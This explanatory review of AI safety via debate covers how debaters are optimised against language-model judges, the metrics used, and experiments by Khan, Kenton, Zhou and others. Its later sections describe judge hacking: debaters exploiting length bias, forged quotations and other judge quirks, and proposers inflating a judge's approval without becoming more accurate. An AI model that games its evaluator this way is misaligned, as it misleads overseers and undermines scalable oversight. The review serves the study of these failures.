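# Optimising AI debaters against model judges, and the risk of overfitting to the judge

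## How debaters are optimised to win, and what is measured

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for the supervisor to check alone. Two language models, the debaters, argue about a question before a judge, and each earns a reward when the judge sides with it. In most recent experiments the judge is also a language model, usually a weaker one. Researchers make the debaters better at winning, either by selecting their most convincing arguments or by training them, and then measure whether the judge's verdicts become more accurate. Accuracy could improve if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. But the reward depends only on the judge's approval, and a model judge makes consistent errors, such as favouring long answers. A debater can exploit such an error, or judge quirk, whether or not its conclusion is true. Judge hacking, a form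 of overfitting to the judge, occurs when optimisation raises the judge's approval by exploiting these quirks and makes its verdicts less accurate.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The agents learn by self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did in Go. After training, people can use the model's opening answer without running a debate.

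Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the final claim in dispute, not everything that bears on the choice. Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time who checks answers directly can solve problems in the class NP, those whose solutions come with a short checkable proof. With optimal play, debate before the same judge can solve problems in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is far larger. However, the theorem lets the theorist choose a suitable judge for each problem, whereas a language model already has errors of its own.

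The argument then depends on what they call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question, as did Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, who asked whether it holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters more skilled than themselves at persuasion and deception.

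Training takes many verdicts, and human judges are too slow and expensive to supply them. Irving and colleagues suggested fitting a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates, with people judging some of the same debates as a check. Experimenters now mostly skip the fitting and prompt an ordinary language model to judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, give lower cost and faster iteration as their reasons. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that developers may well use a previous-generation model to judge the next one during training. A quirk peculiar to one stand-in for a human judge might be an artefact of the experiment, but if developers rely on the model as the actual judge, the same quirk would be a real failure.

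### The games, and the judge's handicap

In assigned-answer debate, the experimenter takes a question with one correct and one incorrect answer and gives each debater one of them to defend. For example, if a story ends with a captain leaving his ship, one debater might have to argue that he fled and the other that he went for help. The judge then picks an answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran three-round debates of this kind on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In each round, both debaters write at the same time, with at most 150 words per argument. Because the sides are assigned, half of the arguments defend a false answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and its opponent defends the other.

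In proposer-critic debate, the proposer writes its own solution to a problem, a critic attacks the solution, and the judge accepts or rejects it. For example, if a proposer answers that 129 three-digit numbers are divisible by 7, the critic could point out that this count includes 98, and that the answer is 128. The critic's instructions vary between experiments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) let the critic decide whether to agree with the proposer. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) forbade the critic to concede anything. Kenton and colleagues (2026) instructed the critic by default to confirm correct solutions, but its reward rose only when the judge rejected them. Some versions let the proposer answer the critic before the verdict.

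In consultancy, a single model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent, often while the judge asks questions. In the story above, the judge might hear only the case that the captain fled. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares it to everyday use of AI systems, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. The comparison is loose because the consultant in the experiments defends the wrong answer half of the time. Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024 that this probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. They also ran open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, to find out how much a protocol would amplify the model's existing mistakes.

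In the proposer-only baseline, a model writes a solution, the judge reads it and accepts or rejects it, and that verdict is the reward. The proposer that answered 129 is rewarded if the judge doesn't notice the 98. Some papers call this consultancy, which is confusing because nobody assigns the model an answer. Others call it RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). It is the natural comparison for proposer-critic debate because, as Elasky and colleagues point out, developers already use language models' ratings to train models in areas where no program can check the work. Any value a critic adds should appear as a difference from this baseline.

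Debate is meant to help a judge who is at a disadvantage to the debaters, so experimenters handicap the judge. One way is to hide the text. Khan and colleagues let the debaters read the story, typically about 7,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the judge saw only the question, the two answers and the arguments. An automatic check marked each quotation that matched the story, because otherwise a debater could invent a plot to suit its answer. With the text hidden, the judge can be as capable a model as the debaters and still be at a disadvantage.

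The other way is to give the debaters and the judge the same problem, but use a less capable model as the judge. In 2026 Kenton and colleagues had a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judge debaters of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the validation problems. The debaters started slightly below that level and passed it after a little training, so the gap between judge and debaters widened during the experiment.

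These handicaps test different things. A judge who cannot see the story has to rely on the debaters, so part of any gain may come from the debaters supplying the right passage, as Elasky and colleagues argue, and not from the judge checking claims better. A judge who can see the whole problem may ignore the arguments and solve it alone. Gains are then harder to get, but this setup is closer to one where the supervisor has all the evidence and still can't follow the reasoning.

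### Selecting arguments and training debaters

The cheapest way to make a debater more persuasive is best-of-n, which leaves the model's weights alone. Khan and colleagues did it as follows, in every round of a debate:

1. The debater writes several candidate arguments for its assigned answer, up to 16 in the main experiments.
2. For each candidate, the experimenters' code builds a transcript with that argument in it. The opponent is writing its own argument at the same moment, so the code fills its place with a dummy reply, which only asserts that the opponent's answer is the best choice.
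3. A preference model, with nearly the same prompt as the judge and no access to the story, reads the transcript. Its score for the candidate is the log probability it gives to the debater's answer.
4. The candidate with the highest score goes into the real debate, and the code discards the rest.

No step of the optimisation uses the correct answer. Khan and colleagues mostly used GPT-4-Turbo for both scoring and judging, so the selection came close to optimising against the judge itself. A held-out judge is a model or human whose preferences played no part in selecting or training the debaters.

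Arcadia Alignment turned best-of-n into something one can calculate. For each question they collected a pool of $N$ solutions, had the judge score them all, and ranked them from 1 (lowest score) to $N$ (highest). Now suppose someone draws $n$ solutions from the pool at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and keeps the best. The probability that every draw has rank $r$ or lower is $(r/N)^n$. The probability that every draw has a rank below $r$ is $((r-1)/N)^n$. The best draw has rank exactly $r$ when the first of these things happens without the second, so

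$$P(\text{rank } r \text{ wins}) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With $n = 1$, every solution has the same chance of being selected, $1/N$. In a pool of 50, increasing $n$ from 1 to 10 raises the chance of selecting the judge's favourite from 2% to about 18%, and the chance of selecting one of its top five to about 65%. As $n$ grows further, the probability concentrates on the favourite. A researcher can therefore control the strength of optimisation by changing $n$, without sampling any new solutions.

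Whether increasing $n$ helps depends on how the judge ranks the pool. With four solutions and $n = 2$, the chances of being selected are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, from the lowest rank to the highest. If three of the solutions are right and the judge ranks the wrong one last, the chance of selecting a right solution rises from 75% at $n = 1$ to about 94%. If the judge ranks the wrong one first, the chance falls to about 56%, and it keeps falling as $n$ increases.

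A critic adds one layer to the calculation. For each solution, Arcadia Alignment sampled a pool of critiques and applied the same formula with the order reversed, since a critic does better when the judge scores the proposer lower. This gives a probability for each critique. Averaging the judge's scores with these probabilities as weights gives the solution's expected score against a critic of that strength, and the proposer's best-of-n then runs on those averages. The strengths of the proposer and the critic can therefore be set separately. The method needs a very large number of samples. With 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each and 20 rebuttals to each critique, the debaters produce about 52,500 texts per question, which cost around $500 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

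Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. The adjusted model then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats for many steps. In their 2026 runs, Kenton and colleagues asked the judge for eight independent votes on each debate. If six went to the proposer, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25, before penalties for breaking the format or the word limit. A single model played both roles under different prompts and learned from both. The judge's weights stayed frozen. The researchers used the answer key only for evaluation, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct final answers directly, as a rough upper limit on what training could achieve.

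Preference training needs only pairs of arguments and a verdict on which argument in each pair is more convincing. Training raises the probability of the preferred argument relative to the other. The common form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a separate scoring model. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters along these lines in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed batch of pairs, so the model gets no verdicts on the new kinds of argument it begins to write until someone collects a fresh batch, whereas reinforcement learning scores new arguments as the model produces them.

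Best-of-n is the most limited of the three methods because it can only choose among responses the model already writes, and it starts afresh with every question. A trained model carries what it learns from one question to the next, so if a phrase sways the judge on every question, training can find it and teach the model to use it everywhere. Arcadia Alignment say their method cannot detect this.

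### What the experimenters count

Win rate is how often the judge sides with a debater. In assigned-answer debate, some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues ran each match twice, swapping the debaters' answers, and averaged the results. They also had the judge read every transcript in both orders, since model judges tend to favour whichever side appears in a particular position. Calculating a win rate doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so debaters can be optimised for it even when nobody has an answer key.

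With many debaters, a table of win rates is awkward to read, and researchers convert it to Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the formula predicts that debater 1 beats debater 2 with frequency

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

A debater has an expected win rate of 50% against an opponent with the same rating, 64% with a lead of 100 points, and 91% with a lead of 400. Khan and colleagues also gave each debater two separate ratings, one for defending the correct answer and one for defending the incorrect answer. The correct-side advantage is the first rating minus the second.

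Ratings have to come from cross-play, meaning matches between different debaters. In self-play, a debater argues against a copy of itself, and in assigned-answer debate every win for one copy is a loss for the other, so its win rate is 50% regardless of skill. Self-play can still be used to measure judge accuracy, which is how often the judge sides with the copy arguing for the correct answer. Khan and colleagues therefore used a cross-play tournament to measure how persuasive each debater was, then had each one debate itself on a separate set of questions to measure judge accuracy.

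A debater's overall Elo rating can rise whether its correct-side advantage grows, shrinks or stays the same. If it gains 100 points on both sides of every question, it has become much more persuasive, but its correct-side advantage hasn't changed, so the Elo formula predicts the same judge accuracy in its self-play debates. If the advantage instead grows from zero to 100 points, predicted judge accuracy rises from 50% to 64%.

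In proposer-critic debate the two roles differ, so the proposer's win rate in self-play can move away from 50%. This rate is still hard to interpret, because it stays flat if both players improve at the same pace. In 2026 Kenton and colleagues addressed this problem by matching proposers from one stage of training with critics from slightly earlier and later stages.

Unlike debate with assigned answers, proposer-critic debate also allows a measure of proposer accuracy, which is how often the proposer's own solution is correct, whatever the judge decides. This is arguably the most important measure, because a user of the trained model would receive the solution. In the mathematics experiments, it covers only the final answer, so a lucky answer reached by bad reasoning counts as correct. Proposer accuracy can also diverge from judge accuracy because, as Arcadia Alignment note, the judge's signal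 only has to be informative on average for the proposer to improve. A strong critic might persuade the judge to reject nearly every solution, which would make judge accuracy poor, but if correct solutions still score slightly higher than incorrect ones, optimisation will favour the correct ones.

Judge accuracy has a weakness of its own in this setting. If 90 of 100 solutions are right, a judge who accepts everything scores 90% without having judged at all. Elasky and colleagues avoid accuracy for this reason and report macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and takes the mean. Kenton and colleagues in 2026 chose the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), and they count a fall in it over the course of training as reward hacking. It uses all four possible outcomes. Let $a$ be the number of right solutions that the judge accepts, $b$ the right ones it rejects,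 $c$ the wrong ones it accepts and $d$ the wrong ones it rejects. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. The coefficient can fall because a proposer persuades the judge to accept wrong solutions or because a critic persuades it to reject right ones.

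An invented case shows how far the measures can diverge. A proposer attempts 100 problems and gets 60 right. At first the judge accepts 48 of the right solutions and 12 of the wrong ones. After optimisation the proposer still gets 60 right, but it presents its work far more convincingly, and the judge now accepts 58 right solutions and 32 wrong ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted (of 60) | 48 | 58 |
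| Wrong solutions accepted (of 40) | 12 | 32 |
| Win rate | 60% | 90% |
| Judge accuracy | 76% | 66% |
| MCC | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Proposer accuracy | 60% | 60% |

Optimisation lowers judge accuracy from 76% (48 right solutions accepted plus 28 wrong ones rejected, out of 100) to 66% (58 plus 8). The MCC falls from (48 × 28 − 12 × 12) / 2,400, which is 0.50, to (58 × 8 − 32 × 2) / 1,470, which is 0.27. Because of the better presentation, the judge accepts ten more right solutions but also twenty more wrong ones. The proposer is no better at solving the problems.

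Someone who saw only the win rate would have recorded a great success. In this extreme case they might have become suspicious, because the judge initially accepted 80% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. At those rates, even a proposer who never made a mistake would win only 80% of the time. A smaller rise, such as from 60% to 75%, would give no such warning. A proposer who now gets 90 of 100 problems right would win 75% of the time if the judge's acceptance rates hadn't changed (72 right solutions and 3 wrong ones accepted). A proposer who still gets only 60 right would have the same win rate if it had learned to persuade the judge to accept 51 right solutions and 24 wrong ones. Distinguishing these cases requires an answer key, which is why so many of the experiments use mathematics, code and puzzles, but the tasks that Irving and colleagues had in mind don't have one.

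## The case that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate

The optimistic view is that a debater who gets better at winning mostly gets better at winning with true answers. This view assumes that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one, and that a competent opponent can show the judge what is wrong with a false answer. Those two premises would let a judge beat chance, but they don't imply that accuracy rises as the debaters improve. For that, extra skill on both sides must also help the debater with the true answer more than the debater with the false one.

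If the captain in the story did go for help, the text probably contains several passages that support this, such as a conversation about the nearest port, and the debater with the true answer can quote any of them. Its opponent has to find lines that, out of context, make the captain look like a coward, and the next paragraph may contradict them. When both debaters are clumsy, neither finds the best passages and the judge has to guess, but when both are skilled, the one with the true answer finds its strong evidence while the other soon runs out of good material.

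*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, formalises the idea that truth is easier to defend. It shows that wherever a debate protocol of the kind it defines exists for a problem, the debater with the correct answer can expect a larger payoff, even with limited computing time. The guarantee depends on a judge who carries out the protocol exactly, so it doesn't cover a language model biased toward long answers. It also concerns the best available strategies, and actual debaters fall short of those. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues reply that even their strong human debaters sometimes misread the story being debated, so such a rule could make an honest debater lose.

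Current models seem to argue better for what they already believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions. They kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded, then ran debates on them with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. The debaters won more often when they defended their own views. But when GPT-5 compared a model's arguments for both sides of a question, it tended to rate the one against the model's own view higher, especially for clarity and relevance. These questions have no agreed right answer, so the debaters' advantage can't have come from better evidence for the truth. The judge may have shared their opinions.

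Debaters arguing for the correct answer can have an advantage for at least two reasons. The evidence may favour the true answer, in which case better debaters should use it more effectively. Or the models may be bad at arguing for claims they think are false, perhaps because developers trained them to be honest, and optimisation could remove that weakness.

### From Elo ratings to judge accuracy

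The Elo formula makes the argument precise. Khan and colleagues give each debater one rating for correct answers, $E_C$, and another for incorrect ones, $E_I$. These two ratings meet in self-play, so with $A = E_C - E_I$ as the correct-side advantage, the formula gives

$$\text{judge accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_I - E_C)/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-A/400}}.$$

An advantage of 200 points, for instance, gives an accuracy of 76%, whatever the debater's overall level.

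Now suppose the judge has a quirk that is worth $q$ points to anyone who uses it, whatever they are arguing for. In self-play both copies use it, and

$$(E_C + q) - (E_I + q) = E_C - E_I = A.$$

A quirk in the judge that helps both sides equally cancels out when both debaters exploit it. For example, imagine a debater that has a 100-point Elo advantage when it argues for the correct answer, and that then discovers a turn of phrase worth 150 points on either side. Against its earlier self, it now wins 81% of the time with the correct answer and 57% with the incorrect one, or 69% on average. It has become much more persuasive by exploiting the judge, but the judge's accuracy in self-play stays at 64%.

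A trick that both sides can use does no damage in this model, which is a real attraction of debate. But it also means that debaters may have exploited a quirk of the judge even if accuracy rises. Suppose a debater learns a trick that adds 100 points to its rating on either side. It also learns to choose better quotations, which add 80 points when it argues for the right answer and 20 when it argues for the wrong one. Its ratings rise by 180 and 120 points respectively. The right side's advantage grows from 100 to 160 points and accuracy rises from 64% to about 72%, although two thirds of the average gain in persuasiveness came from the trick.

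One way the additive model can fail is that a judge's quirk may help one side more than the other. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to. A debater with a true answer has real quotations to use, so forgery probably helps its opponent more. If forgery added 50 points to the correct side and 150 to the incorrect side, it would erase a 100-point advantage for the correct side and leave the judge guessing. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports a one-sided weakness in human judges too. When debates exploited a bias in favour of one side, judges who felt more confident were more likely to follow the bias.

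A trick that both debaters use equally can still lower accuracy if it obscures the substance and makes the judge's choice more random. The 400 in the formula sets how noisy the judge is, so the effect is like raising that number. At 800, an advantage of 200 points gives 64% accuracy instead of 76%. Khan and colleagues' judge already made some random errors, since taking the majority of several verdicts on each debate raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Speaking order could have a similar effect. Carro and colleagues found that judges favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns, which adds noise if the second speaker is equally likely to be right or wrong. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had found no significant difference in accuracy between taking turns and writing simultaneously.

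Finally, a single advantage is an average over questions that may be very different. If the correct side leads by 400 points on half of the questions and has no lead on the rest, average accuracy is about 70%, but the formula predicts 76% from the average lead of 200 points. So it is safer to measure accuracy directly than to calculate it from the ratings.

### The tournament on hidden stories

Khan and colleagues used QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s. They kept questions that every annotator with unlimited time answered correctly, but that fewer than half got right after 45 seconds with the text. Each debate set the correct answer against the wrong answer that annotators found most tempting, so the wrong side had something plausible to argue even though each question had a clear correct answer.

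The 20 debaters were built from four language models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Some sampled a single argument, some used best-of-n with up to 32 candidates, and others used critique-and-refinement. In critique-and-refinement, a critic model that has read the story writes up to 16 critiques of a draft argument, a preference model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft in response. Since GPT-4-Turbo both selected the arguments and judged the debates, this setup was a good test of whether selection this strong would expose the judge's errors.

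The researchers had already dealt with several of those errors. In a preliminary tournament, debaters with a target of 200 or 300 words beat debaters with a target of 100, apparently because the judge favoured longer arguments. The main experiments therefore accepted only arguments of 70 to 150 words, truncating longer ones when there were too few valid candidates. The researchers also counted both orders of each transcript, which balanced out a position bias so strong that the judge sometimes gave over 98% confidence to opposite verdicts on the same arguments. They rewrote the judge's instructions as well, because under early versions it gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones. The results are therefore weaker evidence about a judge whose developers haven't yet found and addressed its main errors.

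The Swiss-style tournament, which matches debaters of similar standing, had 40 pairings, each on 291 questions. Selection helped the weaker models a lot. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 beat the same model with a single sample 77% of the time, a lead of roughly 210 Elo points. The gains levelled off among the strongest debaters, where GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 won only 50.4% of its matches against the best-of-8 version. Critique-and-refinement helped less. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 critiques to choose from won only 50.4% of its matches against its own first drafts, and Khan and colleagues concluded that writing a useful critique is harder than recognising a good argument.

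Debaters had higher ratings when arguing for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and the difference was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. In self-play on 400 new questions, judge accuracy correlated strongly with the debaters' tournament ratings, so selecting for the judge's approval was associated with more accurate verdicts. The trend also appeared with judges whose preferences were not used in the selection.

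In the paper's best-known results, with best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo debaters, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 76% of the time after a debate and 54% after consultancy. It scored 48% without help, which is close to chance, and about 92% with the whole story in front of it. In the Elo model, 76% corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points. The evidence that bears on optimisation is that accuracy was higher with debaters who won more. The difference between 48% and 76% is little evidence of the effect of optimisation, because a judge who knows nothing about a story should benefit from almost any pair of informed debaters.

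The 20 debaters behind that slope differ in their underlying model as well as in how they selected arguments, and the choice of model was the strongest predictor of persuasiveness. Better models also understand the story better, so part of the trend may come from comprehension. The best-of-$n$ comparisons avoid this problem by holding the model fixed. For both GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, accuracy rose along with win rate as $n$ increased.

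### Quotations, rebuttals and concessions

Much of the improvement seems to have come from choosing evidence. Debaters using best-of-n or critique-and-refinement included more verified quotations on average, and stronger debaters preferred longer ones. Khan and colleagues also tested debaters who could only quote and others who could only argue. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone, so arguments apparently helped the wrong side more than the right one.

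This supports the idea that true answers have better evidence behind them, but it depends on the automatic quotation check, whose result persuasion could not change. Khan and colleagues expect useful forms of debate in other fields to need something similar, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics.

The idea that opponents expose false claims by rebutting them has less support. If rebuttals mattered a lot, accuracy should rise with the number of rounds, because the debaters write simultaneously in the first round and have nothing to reply to. But the model judges did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo got markedly worse after that. Khan and colleagues suggest that the incorrect debater becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on. However, their own preference model scored arguments for the incorrect answer lower in later rounds and arguments for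 the correct answer higher, which suggests the opposite. An opponent can still help without rebutting anything, by showing the judge its own quotations.

Concessions could also explain high accuracy. Models trained to be honest and helpful often conceded when assigned a wrong answer, which showed the judge the right one. If the debater with the wrong answer always conceded, accuracy would be 100%, but debate would be useless on questions where the debaters didn't already know the answer. Khan and colleagues therefore tuned their prompts for Elo instead of accuracy, since a debater who concedes loses matches. They also chose tempting wrong answers, which models were more willing to defend.

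Concessions are unlikely to explain why accuracy rose with $n$. The preference model should give a low score to any candidate argument that gives up the assigned answer, so best-of-n should discard it. Discarding concessions helps the incorrect side more, which on its own would shrink the correct side's advantage, but that advantage grew. Honesty training may still have made the debaters worse at subtle deception as well, leaving little of it for best-of-n to select. Khan and colleagues mention this limitation, which is one reason results with selected arguments may not carry over to trained debaters.

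### Why better consultants made the judge less accurate

The same kind of optimisation had the opposite effect in consultancy. As consultants won more often, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50%. The arithmetic shows why. Let $w_C$ be the consultant's win rate when it defends correct answers and $w_I$ its win rate when it defends incorrect ones. It gets each kind half of the time, so

$$\text{judge accuracy} = \frac{w_C + (1 - w_I)}{2}.$$

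A consultant who always wins has $w_C = w_I = 1$, so the judge is right half the time. Any gain in persuasiveness that raises $w_I$ more than $w_C$ lowers accuracy.

An example in Elo points shows how consultancy differs from debate. Suppose a consultant's general skill is worth $s$ points, and a true answer adds 100 points while a false one subtracts 100. With $s = 0$, the consultant wins 64% of the time when right and 36% when wrong, so the judge's accuracy is 64%. With $s = 400$, the consultant wins 95% and 85% of the time, and accuracy falls to 55%. If two debaters are equally skilled, their $s$ terms cancel, which leaves the one with the true answer 200 points ahead and the judge 76% accurate at every level of skill. These invented values give results close to the measured 76% and 54%, but many other values would too.

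Khan and colleagues suggest this happens because honesty training already makes models good at arguing for correct answers, which leaves little room for improvement. Models start out worse at arguing for incorrect answers, and optimisation lets the consultant explore deceptive approaches. The judge could question the consultant, and its accuracy recovered somewhat in longer conversations, as incorrect consultants became less persuasive with each round.

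Newer work also finds that debate helps judges more than consultancy does. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human judges on claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. This comparison suggests that having an opponent helps, but it didn't vary the debaters' skill, so it doesn't show that more persuasive debaters would have made the judges more accurate.

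### Tasks where the trend was weak or absent

Kenton and colleagues looked for the same trend on nine tasks in 2024 and found much less of it. Three were extractive tasks, in which the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Five were closed tasks on school mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, in which the debaters and the judge saw only the question. The last combined text with images.

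To measure persuasiveness they used five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4. The debaters each wrote only an opening argument, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 matches between different debaters. All of the debaters had higher ratings with correct answers. On extractive tasks this advantage grew slightly with overall rating and accuracy rose too. On closed tasks neither showed a clear trend. The abstract of the paper says that stronger debaters increase judge accuracy "though more modestly than in previous studies", which is a fair summary of the average but hides the difference between the two kinds of task. (Their Elo formula uses 500 where Khan and colleagues use 400, so an advantage of 100 points means 61% accuracy on their scale.)

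The best-of-4 result bears more directly on optimisation, because the underlying model stays the same. Selecting among four arguments raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating but didn't significantly raise judge accuracy. We would expect this if both sides gained equally, whether from exploiting a quirk of the judge or from clearer writing. Kenton and colleagues call it a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, since researchers use best-of-n as a stand-in for training that takes less compute. But the test was weak, because they chose among only four candidates, where Khan and colleagues went up to 32, and the debater's own model picked the most persuasive one by comparing them, without using the judge's probabilities.

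A later replication with prompted models used only GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Its researchers generated 100 wrong answers, with supporting reasoning, to set against the correct ones. Seven debaters faced each other in single-turn debates before four judges, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o. Again, more persuasive debaters didn't make the judges more accurate. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

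The replication also found that judges tended to favour debaters from their own model family, which could flatten such a trend. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the Llama 2 7B judge with Llama 2 13B. Kenton and colleagues suspected the same bias in their Gemini judges, which rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities would suggest. This bias raises a debater's rating whichever side it argues, but does not increase its advantage when it argues for the correct answer. If ratings partly reflect this bias, they will predict accuracy less well, even when argumentative skill does help the judge.

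### Does the missing information gap explain the difference?

The obvious difference between the positive and negative results is that in the positive ones the debaters had read something the judge had not. Kenton and colleagues provide the best evidence that this matters, since they found the trend on extractive tasks but not on closed ones, with the same debaters and the same judge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which also uses the QuALITY setup, plausibly argues that hiding the text forces the judge to decide based on the quality of the arguments. When the judge can fall back on its own answer, a better debater has little influence. Consistent with this, the five debaters' ratings were closer together on closed tasks, which also made any trend harder to detect.

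Khan and colleagues had run into the same difficulty before they chose QuALITY. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten standard benchmarks, it did worse than the best single-model method on all of them except TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Using Claude 2 to judge GPT-4 didn't help, even though the debaters were more capable than the judge. Khan and colleagues suspected that the weaker judge couldn't deliberate well enough to use the arguments.

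Kenton and colleagues' study of the judge's mistakes supports that suspicion. They read 12 debates on logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had picked the wrong side, and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's faulty logic. In many of these debates, the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, as the optimistic argument requires, but the judge failed to recognise this. More persuasive debaters wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, whereas a judge with better logic might. The models were from 2023 and 2024, so the failures on closed tasks may partly reflect how weak the judges were at the time.

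In the experiments with an information gap, the judge also had a quotation checker, so the experiments don't separate the effects of the two. On extractive tasks, the judge could be certain that a quoted passage was real, whereas on the maths problems it had to check each step itself. The hidden text alone may therefore not explain why persuasive debaters were more truthful. When Khan and colleagues kept the story hidden but left out the quotations, accuracy fell. They tested this only with best-of-16, so it's unclear whether accuracy would still have risen with $n$ without verified quotations.

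## The case that optimised debaters exploit the judge's errors

Khan and colleagues' judge, a language model, could rely on the quotation checker but had to assess everything else the debaters wrote by itself. The pessimistic view of optimisation concerns the rest of the debate, where nothing corrects the judge's mistakes.

A debater's only reward is the judge's approval, so training or selection strengthens whatever raises approval, and works fastest on changes the model can make easily. On a hard problem, making a wrong answer more convincing is often easier than finding the right one, so much of the optimisation will go into exploiting the judge's errors. True answers may start with an advantage, but on this view it won't last, because a debater can improve its presentation on every question but its knowledge only on some.

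Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, makes this precise for a proposer with no critic. Let $a$ be the proposer's accuracy, $t$ the share of right solutions that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The proposer's win rate is

$$w = at + (1-a)f,$$

and the amount by which approval exceeds accuracy is

$$w - a = (1-a)f - a(1-t) \le 1 - a.$$

A proposer that gets 90% of problems right can raise its win rate at most 10 points above its accuracy without solving more problems, while one that gets 20% right can raise it by up to 80 points.

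Zhou tested this on GSM8K by having Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer without working through the problems first. The model wrote four answers to each training question, judged them itself, and learned by DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. Its accuracy started at 21%. As judge, it accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, so its win rate, the share of all answers accepted, was 72%. At those rates, correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of acceptance by 31 points. Making the answer fully convincing while it is still wrong raises that chance by 35 points and doesn't require solving the problem.

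After two rounds of training, the win rate was 94% and accuracy was 20%. The judge now accepted 91% of wrong answers, so being right raised the chance of winning by only about 6 points. Exploiting the judge had removed most of the reward for correctness. When Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with an answer key and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between approval and accuracy hardly moved, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

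The effect depended heavily on how often the proposer was wrong. When the model could reason step by step, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. On TruthfulQA, where it started at 89%, there was no inflation. An exploitable judge also doesn't guarantee exploitation, at least over short runs. With Gemma 3 12B as proposer and judge, three of five runs inflated the judge's approval. But people want debate for problems that are hard for the models involved, and those are the problems where a proposer has the most wrong answers to make convincing.

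Selection alone can also exploit a judge's errors. On recent programming problems, Zhou had a 1.7B model write 16 programs per problem and let the same model choose among them. Going from one candidate to the best of 16 raised the share of programs that passed hidden tests from 27% to 29%, but widened the gap between the judge's approval and that share from 20 to 59 points. Khan and colleagues also used best-of-16, and their judge became more accurate, but their debaters had opponents and verified quotations.

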